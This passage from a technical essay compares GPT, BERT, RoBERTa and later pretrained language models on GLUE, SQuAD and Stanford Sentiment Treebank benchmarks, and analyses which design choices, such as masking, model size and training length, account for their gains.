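| MRPC (F1) | Paraphrases | 86.0 | 82.3 | −26% |
| STS-B (correlation) | Sentence similarity | 81.0 (ensemble) | 82.0 | – |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 93.2 | 91.3 | −28% |
| CoLA (correlation) | Grammaticality | 35.0 | 45.4 | – |

GPT's scores all came from single models, but several of the earlier scores came from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, so the comparison understates GPT's lead over other single models. The earlier MultiNLI record came from an ensemble of three copies of the network in *Stochastic Answer Networks for Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Duh and Gao, 2018). One copy scored 79.3% and 78.7%, so among single models GPT led by 2.8 and 2.7 points instead of 1.5 and 1.3. On SNLI, GPT was 1.2 points ahead of the single-model ELMo system.

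The Story Cloze result overstates GPT's lead, because 86.5% was the score of its best run. According to Hugging Face, a company that reimplemented the model, the median run scored 85.8%, which reduces the lead from 8.9 to 8.2 points.

Some of the large gains were on tests with little competition. The previous best results on QNLI, CoLA and QQP were baselines from the GLUE paper, which was only two months old. On SNLI, which researchers had been working on since 2015, GPT gained just 0.6 points. But GPT didn't beat every GLUE baseline, and on RTE it scored 5.7 points below the best one.

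RTE has only 2,490 training examples, and Radford and colleagues thought that training on several tasks would help. Phang and colleagues confirmed this by training GPT on MultiNLI and RTE together, which raised its RTE development accuracy from 54.2% to 68.6%. Training on MultiNLI first and then on RTE raised it to 70.4%. On the test set, training on an intermediate task raised RTE accuracy from 56.0% to 69.1% and MRPC F1 from 82.3 to 87.7, both above the earlier records. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples alone evidently did not bring out all that the pretrained network could do.

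GPT's lower score than the record on SST-2 may be mostly due to variation between training runs. When Phang and colleagues trained GPT on an intermediate task before fine-tuning it on SST-2, none of the tasks they tried improved its development score over ordinary fine-tuning. Their test entry, apparently the ordinary fine-tuned model, scored 93.1%, almost equal to the record.

### Removing parts of GPT

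Radford and colleagues retrained GPT without the auxiliary objective, without pretraining, and with an LSTM in place of the transformer.

| Dataset | GPT | No auxiliary objective | No pretraining | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 45.4 | 47.9 | 18.9 | 30.3 |
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| MRPC | 82.3 | 84.9 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| STS-B | 82.0 | 83.2 | 30.9 | 71.8 |
| QQP | 70.3 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 68.1 |
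| MultiNLI | 81.8 | 81.1 | 75.7 | 73.7 |
| QNLI | 88.1 | 86.9 | 71.2 | 81.1 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| Average | 74.7 | 75.0 | 59.9 | 69.1 |

Pretraining raised the average by 14.8 points. About two thirds of this came from STS-B and CoLA, and the average gain on the other six datasets was 6.7 points. The network without pretraining was a weak baseline, since even its word vectors started as random values. On MultiNLI it scored 75.7%, while Liu, Duh and Gao's single model, which used GloVe, averaged 79.0% over the two test sets. GPT gained 6.1 points over the same network without pretraining, but only 2.8 over a good task-specific network with pretrained word vectors.

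The auxiliary objective made little difference on average. Radford and colleagues concluded that it helps with larger datasets and not with smaller ones, but the results fit this pattern only loosely. It helped on the tiny RTE dataset and hurt on SST-2, which has 67,000 examples.

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* also tested how many of the pretrained layers were useful by copying only some of them and starting the rest from random weights. On MultiNLI and RACE, copying the token vectors improved results, and so did copying each additional layer. Transferring all 12 layers improved results on MultiNLI by up to 9%.

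GPT had learned some of what it needed for these tasks before fine-tuning. To classify a film review, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the language model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". This reached about 80% on SST-2 without any labelled examples, compared with 82.7% for Kim's network with random word vectors, which was trained on the labelled data. Scores from this kind of test rose steadily during pretraining. On reading comprehension, however, a similar method scored lower than a simple word-matching baseline.

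### LSTM or transformer?

Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points. The LSTM was nearly as good on sentiment and slightly better on MRPC, but it scored 8.1 points lower on MultiNLI, where it did worse than a transformer that had not been pretrained. Like fine-tuned ELMo, the LSTM was probably weak at comparing two sentences.

This test probably exaggerates the transformer's advantage, because the LSTM had only one layer of 2,048 units and was much smaller than ELMo's. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned ELMo itself and got a GLUE score of 62.2, compared with 74.1 for GPT, but their version encoded the sentences in each pair separately, with no attention between them. Separate encoding can't explain its score of 16.2 on CoLA, which has single sentences, when a frozen ELMo with a task-specific network had reached 35.0. Much of ELMo's deficit must therefore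 come from the difficulty of fine-tuning it.

In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) compared the networks as sources of frozen features. They trained two-way language models on the same corpus with LSTMs, a transformer and a convolutional network, then passed the frozen vectors to the same task-specific networks. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 40 means that prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely words. The weights column excludes the input and output layers.

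| Pretrained network | Weights (millions) | Perplexity | MultiNLI, matched | Semantic roles (F1) | Sentence structure (F1) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GloVe) | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 76 | 39.7 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 151 | 37.5 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 38 | 40.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
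| Convolutional, 16 layers | 67 | 44.5 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

Here the LSTMs were slightly better than the transformer on every task. On MultiNLI, the two-layer LSTM led by 0.2 points, while the transformer had led by 8.1 in Radford and colleagues' test. The easiest explanation for the difference is that, in the frozen setup, a task-specific network with its own attention layer compared the premise with the hypothesis, so the pretrained network didn't have to. In addition, the corpus consisted of shuffled sentences, so the transformer couldn't learn from longer passages.

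The transformer reached these scores with half the weights of the two-layer LSTM. It also ran about three times as fast on batches of 64 sentences, although the LSTM's code was less optimised. Peters and colleagues deliberately compared language models of similar skill, so their scores don't show which network would have learned more from the same amount of computation.

Later experiments suggest that this was a large advantage. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. However, the transformers included some refinements from after 2017, and the largest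 model had only 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

The transformer's contribution was thus mainly practical. It needed less compute in pretraining to reach a given quality, and it could compare two texts without extra layers. Radford and colleagues also credit its ability to use long passages, which fits the gains on RACE and Story Cloze, but they didn't test this by training GPT on shuffled sentences. OpenAI's post left open how much of the benefit came from handling longer context and how much from world knowledge.

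### Method and score

Sebastian Ruder, who developed ULMFiT with Howard, describes ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT in his essay *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* as a shift from pretraining a network's first layer to pretraining the entire model. This description fits GPT best, because ELMo still needed task-specific networks and ULMFiT handled only single texts.

GPT's average gain was more modest, from the previous GLUE score of 68.9 to 72.8. On MultiNLI, it scored 2.0 points higher than the best frozen features in Peters and colleagues' comparison. Those features fed a network designed specifically for entailment, whereas GPT added only a delimiter and a few thousand new weights for the task.

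Radford and colleagues tested GPT only on tasks where the answer is a label, a rating or a choice between given options. They reported no results on SQuAD, where the system has to mark the answer within a passage. Devlin and colleagues argued that a left-to-right network was poorly suited to such tasks.

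## What BERT added to GPT: direction, size and data

In GPT, a word's vector can draw only on the word itself and the words before it. Devlin and colleagues changed the pretraining task so that every layer of their transformer, BERT, could use the words on both sides. BERT was also pretrained on more text than GPT, and its larger version had about three times as many weights. Devlin and colleagues attribute most of BERT's improvement to the use of both directions and the new training tasks. Their own experiments support this for SQuAD, but on MultiNLI about half of the gain came from size.

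### Masked language modelling

A transformer that uses the words on both sides of a position can't learn by predicting the next word, because the next word would be part of its input. Hiding each word only from its own position fails when the network has more than one layer. Suppose the network has to predict "hotel" in "The hotel was full, so we slept in the car". In the first layer, the vector for "full" takes in information from "hotel". In the second layer, the position of "hotel" can get that information back from the vector for "full".

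BERT avoids this by altering the text before the network processes it:

1. Choose 15% of the tokens at random.
2. Replace each chosen token with a special mask symbol (80% of the time) or a random token (10%), or leave it unchanged (10%).
3. Run the altered text through the network, with attention in both directions.
4. At each chosen position, use the top-layer vector to give every token in the vocabulary a probability, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the original token.

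If $M$ is the set of chosen positions and $\tilde t_1,\dots,\tilde t_N$ is the altered text, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(t_i\mid \tilde t_1,\dots,\tilde t_N)$$

In a sequence of 512 tokens, the procedure chooses about 77, of which it masks 61, replaces 8 at random and leaves 8 unchanged. If it chooses "hotel", the network usually receives the mask symbol in that position, but it may receive a random word, as in "The banana was full", or "hotel" itself. In all three cases the network must predict "hotel". A left-to-right model would have to predict the word from "The" alone, whereas BERT can also use "full" and "slept".

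BERT uses a mixture of replacements because the mask symbol never occurs in the labelled tasks. Since any token could be a wrong one, the network has to compute a useful vector for every position, not just the masked ones. The mixture made little difference to fine-tuning. When Devlin and colleagues used the mask symbol every time, MultiNLI accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 84.2% for the mixture. With frozen features, which can't adapt to text without masks, using only the mask symbol lowered F1 on named-entity recognition from 94.9 to 94.0.

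Masking makes training less efficient, because BERT learns from only 15% of the tokens in each pass, while GPT learns from nearly all of them.

### Next-sentence prediction and the output layers

BERT's other pretraining task is next-sentence prediction. Each training input consists of two passages, which are usually longer than a sentence. Half the time the second passage follows the first in the corpus, and otherwise it comes from elsewhere. After "the man went to the store", for example, "he bought a gallon of milk" is a true continuation and "penguins are flightless birds" is not. Every input begins with a classification symbol, and BERT uses that symbol's top-layer vector to decide whether the passages are consecutive. Devlin and colleagues added this task because entailment and question answering depend on how two texts relate. The task is fairly easy, and the finished model gets 97–98%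 of pairs right.

For entailment, fine-tuning BERT adds an output layer on top of the vector for the classification symbol, which is the first token. GPT has to use the last token because its earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, but BERT's attention runs in both directions, so its first token can also use the whole input.

SQuAD requires a decision about every token in the passage. BERT learns a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$ during fine-tuning. If $T_i$ is the top-layer vector of token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

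$$P_i=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

The same formula with $E$ gives the end, and the system returns the stretch from $i$ to $j$ with the highest $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$. In the smaller version of BERT, $S$ and $E$ add only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights.

A left-to-right network is at a clear disadvantage with this output layer. Suppose the question is "Who wrote the play?" and the passage begins "Shaw wrote the play in 1912". The vector for "Shaw" can reflect the question, which comes first in the input, but not the words after "Shaw" in the passage, so it gives little reason to pick "Shaw" as the answer.

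### Every difference from GPT

The smaller BERT is the same size as GPT, but the two differ in several other ways.

| | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining task | Predict the next token | Recover hidden tokens; judge whether passages are consecutive |
| Attention | Earlier positions only | Both directions |
| Network | 12 layers, about 110 million weights | 12 layers, 110 million weights; or 24 layers, 340 million |
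| Text | BooksCorpus (800 million words) | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia (3.3 billion words) |
| Words per training step | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 1 million |
| Vocabulary | About 40,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
| Separator and classification symbols | New in fine-tuning | Learned in pretraining, along with vectors that mark the first and second passage |
| Fine-tuning objective | Labelled task and language modelling | Labelled task only |
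| Fine-tuning learning rate | The same for most tasks | Best of four on each task's development data |

The figures for words per step may exaggerate the difference between BERT and GPT. For 90% of its training, BERT used sequences of 128 tokens instead of 512. Unless Devlin and colleagues put more sequences into each of those steps, a step contained about 33,000 tokens, the same as in GPT. Devlin and colleagues also list GPT's fine-tuning learning rate as 0.00005, but Radford and colleagues' paper gives it as 0.0000625.

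To separate the new tasks from the other differences, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of the smaller BERT, using BERT's text, input format and fine-tuning procedure. It scored 82.1% on the MultiNLI development data, the same as GPT's score on the matched test data. The two sets contain different examples, but the smaller BERT's scores on them were only 0.2 points apart. The extra text, larger batches and tuned learning rates therefore seem to have added very little in total on MultiNLI. They may have added slightly more, because the left-to-right version lacked GPT's auxiliary objective, which had raised GPT's score on this task by 0.7 points.

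### Splitting the gain into steps

Devlin and colleagues' results can be used to separate the effects of three changes to the left-to-right version: masked language modelling, next-sentence prediction and the larger network. All scores are on development data.

| Task | Left-to-right | Masked | With next-sentence prediction | Larger network | Share from masking | Share from next-sentence prediction | Share from size |
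|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.1 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 40% | 11% | 49% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 77.8 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 90.9 | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| SQuAD, with a BiLSTM on the left-to-right model | 84.9 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 90.9 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 77.5 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 31% | 6% | 63% |

On MultiNLI, masking added 1.8 of the 4.5 points and size added 2.2. On SQuAD, masking added 10.1 of the 13.1 points, but much of that gain came from starting with a weak left-to-right model. When Devlin and colleagues put a randomly initialized BiLSTM on top of that model, its F1 rose from 77.8 to 84.9, 70% of the way to the masked model. The BiLSTM let each token's vector reflect the words after it, although it learned to use them only from the labelled data. Measured from this stronger baseline, masking accounts for half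 of the gain on SQuAD.

The BiLSTM didn't help on the other tasks. It left MultiNLI unchanged at 82.1% and lowered MRPC to 75.7%. In these tasks the output layer needs only one vector, and the last token in a left-to-right model can already draw on the whole input.

The shares also depend on the order of the changes. Devlin and colleagues enlarged the network only after switching to masked language modelling, and they didn't train a large left-to-right model. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, provide the missing combination with newer networks. They trained pairs of transformers, called Ettin, on identical text with identical settings, except that one model in each pair was left-to-right and the other masked. Two of the sizes are fairly close to BERT's. Their accuracies on MultiNLI were:

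| | 150 million weights | 400 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Masked | 89.2 | 91.3 |

The total gain from the weakest model to the strongest is 5.7 points. If masking is added first, it contributes 3.6 points (63% of the total) and size contributes 2.1. If size is added first, it contributes 2.6 points and masking contributes 3.1 (54%). The shares depend on the order because masking helped the smaller model more than the larger one. Masking's average share over the two orders is 59%. BERT's 40% on MultiNLI could change by a similar amount if a large left-to-right version existed.

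### How much did size help?

Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT in six sizes. The perplexities below are for predicting hidden words from context on both sides, so they aren't comparable with GPT's 18.4.

| Layers | Attention heads | Numbers per vector | MultiNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 768 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 5.84 |
| 6 | 3 | 768 | 80.6 | 90.7 | 82.2 | 5.24 |
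| 6 | 12 | 768 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 12 | 768 | 84.4 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 3.99 |
| 12 | 16 | 1,024 | 85.7 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 3.54 |
| 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 3.23 |

Every increase in size improved all three tasks, even MRPC, where a larger network might have overfit the roughly 3,600 training examples. Going from the smallest network to the largest removed 40% of the errors on MRPC and 39% on MultiNLI, which has 392,000 training examples. However, the step from BERT's smaller version to its larger one helped MRPC less, removing 8% of the errors there compared with 14% on MultiNLI.

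The larger version also scored higher on the test sets of other small datasets, raising accuracy on RTE from 66.4% to 70.1% and the correlation on CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, from 52.1 to 60.5. Fine-tuning it was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues ran it several times and kept the run with the best development score. This selection may have contributed a little to the gains.

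In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, doubling the layers of a frozen ELMo-style model brought little improvement. Devlin and colleagues suspect that a larger pretrained network helps more when it is fine-tuned, even when labelled data are scarce, because very few weights have to be learned from scratch. They didn't compare frozen features from networks of different sizes, which would have tested this.

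### RoBERTa: the same network, trained for longer

BERT's larger version was far from the limit of what its network could do. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the network and the masked language modelling task but changed how they trained it. They used much larger batches, fed the network full-length sequences from the start and dropped next-sentence prediction. They also drew new masks each time a text came up, where BERT had reused a fixed set. These are development scores for the large network:

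| Model | Text | Sequences per step | Steps | MultiNLI | SQuAD (F1) | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 256 | 1,000,000 | 86.6 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 8,000 | 100,000 | 89.0 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much text | 8,000 | 100,000 | 89.3 | 94.0 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much text | 8,000 | 300,000 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 96.1 |
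| RoBERTa | Ten times as much text | 8,000 | 500,000 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 96.4 |

On nearly the same text as BERT, RoBERTa's training procedure added 2.4 points on MultiNLI, slightly more than BERT had gained by tripling its size. Much of this probably came from more training, since RoBERTa processed about three times as many sequences as BERT. Training on ten times as much text for the same number of steps added only 0.3 points, and training five times as long on this larger corpus added another 0.9. Liu and colleagues didn't train for 500,000 steps on the books and Wikipedia alone, so some of the benefit of longer training may depend on having enough new text. The added text was also more varied, and they didn't test the effects of variety and quantity separately.

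Batch size alone made little difference. When the smaller network made a fixed number of passes through the text, its MultiNLI accuracy was 84.7% with 256 sequences per step, 85.2% with 2,000 and 84.6% with 8,000. BERT's larger batches are therefore unlikely to explain much of its lead over GPT, except by increasing the amount of text the network processed.

RoBERTa also casts doubt on next-sentence prediction. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller network with different inputs, and report the median of five fine-tuning runs:

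| Training input | Next-sentence prediction | MultiNLI | SQuAD (F1) | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages | Yes | 84.0 | 90.4 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Two single sentences | Yes | 82.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Continuous text | No | 84.7 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | No | 84.7 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

Removing next-sentence prediction was harmless or slightly helpful on every benchmark except SST-2, where the difference was tiny. Devlin and colleagues had found the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment may have dropped the objective but kept the paired passages, so that half the inputs still combined two unrelated texts. This would have shortened the continuous passages the model could learn from, with no benefit. The 0.5 points that next-sentence prediction added on MultiNLI in the decomposition may therefore reflect the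 input format. Its largest effect in Devlin and colleagues' experiments was 3.5 points on QNLI, which Liu and colleagues left out of their comparison.

Liu and colleagues' small network, trained with next-sentence prediction and paired passages, reached 90.4 F1 on SQuAD. That was 1.9 points above Devlin and colleagues' small network and within half a point of their large one. The 2.4 points that the decomposition assigns to size on SQuAD would have been harder to gain over a better-trained small network.

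### Matched tests of direction

Liu and colleagues trained no left-to-right model, so RoBERTa doesn't test whether masked language modelling itself is better than predicting the next word. Weller and colleagues trained a masked model and a left-to-right model at each of six sizes, using up to 2 trillion tokens, or a third of that for the largest pair.

| Weights | Left-to-right, MultiNLI | Masked, MultiNLI | Errors removed |
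|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 77.6 | 79.5 | 8% |
| 32 million | 80.4 | 83.4 | 15% |
| 68 million | 83.9 | 87.0 | 19% |
| 150 million | 85.6 | 89.2 | 25% |
| 400 million | 88.2 | 91.3 | 26% |
| 1 billion | 89.9 | 91.8 | 19% |

The masked model scored higher at every size, and with 150 million weights it beat the left-to-right model with 400 million. When both had 150 million, it led by 3.6 points. That is twice the 1.8 that Devlin and colleagues found with a slightly smaller network, so their experiment doesn't seem to have exaggerated the value of masking. The advantage was specific to understanding tasks. On a set of ten tests that mostly suit text generators, the left-to-right model with 400 million weights averaged 53.1 and the masked one 48.2.

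*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 100 billion tokens, with more kinds of task. The scores below are for models with 610 million weights, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. The model in the last column spent about a quarter of its training predicting the next word and the rest recovering hidden words.

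| Task | Left-to-right | Masked | Left-to-right, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| MultiNLI | 75.5 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Names (F1) | 92.2 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 69.4 | 77.8 | 79.2 |

As in BERT's decomposition, masking made a large difference on SQuAD and hardly any on SST-2. But the 7.1-point gap on MultiNLI is about twice the one Weller and colleagues found, and the fine-tuning procedure may be one reason. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues pretrained the left-to-right models with attention in one direction, then fine-tuned them with attention in both. Devlin and colleagues had found that the same switch lowered scores. Fine-tuning also used at most 32,000 examples per task, so the models had little time to adapt. All the scores are low for networks of this size.

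The left-to-right model was slightly ahead at recognising names, which is more surprising because Devlin and colleagues had warned that such a model could do badly on tasks that need a decision about each word. Access to the following words during fine-tuning probably helped, and recognising a name may require less context than finding an answer.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that left-to-right models learn faster at first. After 5,000 training steps, the left-to-right model scored 66.8% on MultiNLI and the masked model 56.9%. By 10,000 steps, the masked model was ahead, 73.4% to 69.8%. The masked model may have started more slowly because it learns from only some of the tokens, although Devlin and colleagues had seen their masked model take the lead almost immediately.

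The two 2025 papers reach different conclusions about whether a finished left-to-right model can catch up through masked training. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments, 22,000 more steps of masked training raised such a model from 75.5% to 84.0% on MultiNLI, above a masked model that received the same extra training. Weller and colleagues' left-to-right model with 400 million weights fell from 88.2% to 87.6% after a similar amount. Weller and colleagues attribute the earlier gain to a small training corpus, where learning from every token is an advantage. Both groups added roughly 50 billion tokens, but this was half of the original training for Gisserot-Boukhlef's model and about 2.5% for Weller's.

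A model can also use both directions without masks. The model in *XLNet* (2019) predicts the words of a text in varying orders, so it can use words from either side. With BERT's text and training settings, it scored 88.4% on MultiNLI and 94.0 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 87.3% and 92.8 for the best of three versions of BERT. On RTE it led by 7.2 points. But RoBERTa reached 89.0% and 93.6 on nearly the same text by training a masked model for longer, so the choice between the two pretraining tasks mattered no more than the amount of training.

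### New idea or scale?

The task of predicting a missing word from the text on both sides is older than BERT. Psychologists and teachers knew it as the cloze test, which dates from 1953, and word2vec's CBOW did something similar with a small window of words. Devlin and colleagues also cite a 2016 system that used LSTMs to predict a single word from both sides. BERT's new idea was to hide words from a deep transformer, so that every layer could combine the two directions, and then to fine-tune the whole network.

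On MultiNLI, bidirectional pretraining accounted for about 40% of BERT's gain over its left-to-right version, or around half if next-sentence prediction is counted with it, and size accounted for the rest. On SQuAD, it accounted for about three quarters of the gain when the left-to-right model had a minimal output layer, and half when that model had a BiLSTM on top. The MultiNLI test scores give a similar split. The smaller BERT, which was the same size as GPT, beat GPT by 2.5 points, and the larger BERT added another 2.1.

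Left-to-right models could also have reached BERT's scores through scale. Weller and colleagues' model with 150 million weights scored 85.6% on MultiNLI, compared with the 85.4% they list for the smaller BERT. Their model with 400 million weights scored 88.2%, compared with 86.3% for the larger BERT. Both models had a more modern design than BERT and trained on hundreds of times as much text. Masking let BERT reach its scores in 2018 with a few billion words.

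## Sentiment: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 2013–2019

On the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), BERT scored 94.9% and GPT 91.3%. A recurrent language model trained on Amazon reviews had already reached 91.8% in April 2017, and its successor reached 93.2% that December. BERT's gain over the successor was 1.7 points, compared with 3.6 over GPT.

### A label for every phrase

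Socher and colleagues took sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and used a parser to divide each one into a tree of phrases. In "not very good", for example, "very" and "good" form a phrase, which then combines with "not". Three crowdworkers rated each of the 215,154 distinct phrases on a slider with 25 positions. They saw the phrases in random order, so the rest of the sentence couldn't influence them. Few of them used the ends of the slider, and Socher and colleagues merged the ratings into five labels. SST-2 drops the neutral sentences, which leaves 1,821 of the 2,210 test sentences.

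The phrase labels greatly increase the amount of training data. SST-2 has only 6,920 training sentences, but 76,961 labels if the phrases are included.

### How the recursive tensor network handles "not"

The treebank came with a new model, the recursive neural tensor network. It starts with a vector for each word and combines vectors up the tree, always with the same weights. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the vectors of "not", "very" and "good", it computes

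$$p_1=f\left(\begin{bmatrix}b\\c\end{bmatrix}^{\top}V\begin{bmatrix}b\\c\end{bmatrix}+W\begin{bmatrix}b\\c\end{bmatrix}\right),\qquad p_2=f\left(\begin{bmatrix}a\\p_1\end{bmatrix}^{\top}V\begin{bmatrix}a\\p_1\end{bmatrix}+W\begin{bmatrix}a\\p_1\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The function $f$ (tanh) maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. A classifier predicts a label from the vector at every node in the tree, and training reduces the total error over all nodes. An ordinary recursive network has only $W$, which adds up contributions from the two parts. The tensor $V$ lets the network also multiply entries of one part by entries of the other.

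Suppose each vector has two entries, one for sentiment and one for negation, with "not" at (0, 1) and "very good" at (0.8, 0). $W$ copies the sentiment of the right-hand phrase, and $V$ adds −1.5 times the product of the left-hand negation and the right-hand sentiment. The new sentiment is

$$\tanh(0.8-1.5\times1\times0.8)=\tanh(-0.4)=-0.38$$

For "not terrible", with "terrible" at (−0.8, 0), the same weights give +0.38. Without $V$, "not" can only add a fixed amount before the tanh, so the −1.2 that moves "very good" from 0.8 to −0.4 would also move "terrible" from −0.8 to −2. Real networks have 25 to 35 entries per vector, so an ordinary recursive network can partly avoid this problem.

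The table gives scores on whole sentences and on all phrases. The last column is the share of 21 positive sentences that the model correctly switched to negative when they were negated.

| System | SST-2 | SST-5 | SST-5, all phrases | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (support vector machine) | 79.4 | 40.7 | 64.3 | – |
| Word counts (naive Bayes) | 81.8 | 41.0 | 67.2 | – |
| Counts of words and word pairs (naive Bayes) | 83.1 | 41.9 | 71.0 | 19.0 |
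| Average of word vectors | 80.1 | 32.7 | 73.3 | – |
| Ordinary recursive network | 82.4 | 43.2 | 79.0 | 33.3 |
| Recursive network with a matrix for each word | 82.9 | 44.4 | 78.7 | 52.4 |
| Recursive tensor network | 85.4 | 45.7 | 80.7 | 71.4 |

The tensor network handled negation much better than a model that counted words and word pairs, although the test was tiny (the network got 15 sentences right and the counting model got 4). On SST-2 as a whole, the network led by only 2.3 points. Earlier systems had scored below 80% on two-label sentiment, and with the new data even the counting model beat that. Part of the rise to 85.4% therefore came from the new labels, and perhaps from dropping neutral sentences, rather than from the network. Scores on all phrases are much higher than scores on whole sentences because most short phrases are neutral.

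### The scores by date

The tensor network used no pretraining, since its word vectors started as random numbers. *Paragraph vectors*, which represent a whole text by one learned vector, overtook it on the treebank in 2014, according to *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?* (2015). Kim's convolutional network and the Tree-LSTM of Tai and colleagues then combined pretrained word vectors with new network designs.

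The 2016 scores below come from McCann and colleagues' comparison of single models. The SST-5 record of 56.2% comes from NLP-progress, a website that collects published results. Each test score in bold is the highest in the table up to its date.

| Date | System | SST-2 | SST-5 | Pretraining beyond word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Recursive tensor network | **85.4** | **45.7** | No |
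| 2014 | Convolutional network (Kim) | **87.2** | **48.0** | No |
| 2015 | Tree-LSTM (Tai and colleagues) | **88.0** | **51.0** | No |
| 2016 | Neural semantic encoder | **89.7** | – | No |
| 2016 | Neural tree indexer | – | **53.1** | No |
| Early 2017 | Previous records (SST-2: 30 models combined) | **90.2** | **53.6** | No |
| April 2017 | Sentiment neuron | **91.8** | 52.9 | Yes, Amazon reviews |
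| August 2017 | CoVe | 90.3 | **53.7** | Yes, translation |
| December 2017 | Sparse successor to the sentiment neuron | **93.2** | – | Yes, Amazon reviews |
| February 2018 | ELMo | – | **54.7** | Yes, news |
| 2018 | BiLSTM variant with CoVe (Brahma) | – | **56.2** | Yes, translation |
| April 2018 | ELMo in a GLUE baseline | 91.6 | – | Yes, news |
| June 2018 | GPT | 91.3 | – | Yes, books |
| October 2018 | BERT, smaller version | 93.5 | – | Yes, books and Wikipedia |
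| October 2018 | BERT, larger version | **94.9** | – | Yes, books and Wikipedia |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | 96.4 (development data) | – | Yes, books, Wikipedia and web text |
| October 2019 | BERT, larger version | – | 55.5 | Yes, books and Wikipedia |

Accuracy on SST-2 rose by 9.5 points from the tensor network to BERT, and 7.8 of those points (82%) came before BERT. BERT's own gain of 1.7 points removed a quarter of the remaining errors.

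### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model, an LSTM variant with one layer of 4,096 units, predicted text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Training took a month on four GPUs. The model achieved 1.12 bits per byte, which means it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 0.46.

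They then froze the model, ran it over each sentence and kept its final state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. The only part trained on labels was a linear classifier, with weights $w$ chosen to minimise

$$-\sum_n \log p(y_n\mid h_n;w)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{4096}|w_i|$$

The first term is the error on the correct labels $y_n$. The second penalises every weight that isn't zero, so the classifier drops numbers that contribute little. This simple classifier scored 91.8% on SST-2, 1.6 points above the ensemble of 30 models. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reported that 11 labelled examples were enough to match Kim's network and 232 to match the ensemble. Both earlier systems had used all 6,920 training sentences.

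The classifier used surprisingly few of the 4,096 units, and one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. On the longer IMDb reviews, a threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units. The unit's value shifts sharply as the model processes words like "best" and "horrendous". When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at a positive value, the model generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and when they fixed it at a negative value, it generated complaints.

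This result was probably not specific to one training run. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second model, whose best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDb. Radford and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to track sentiment because sentiment helps predict the rest of a review, but they do not explain why so much of the information ended up in one unit.

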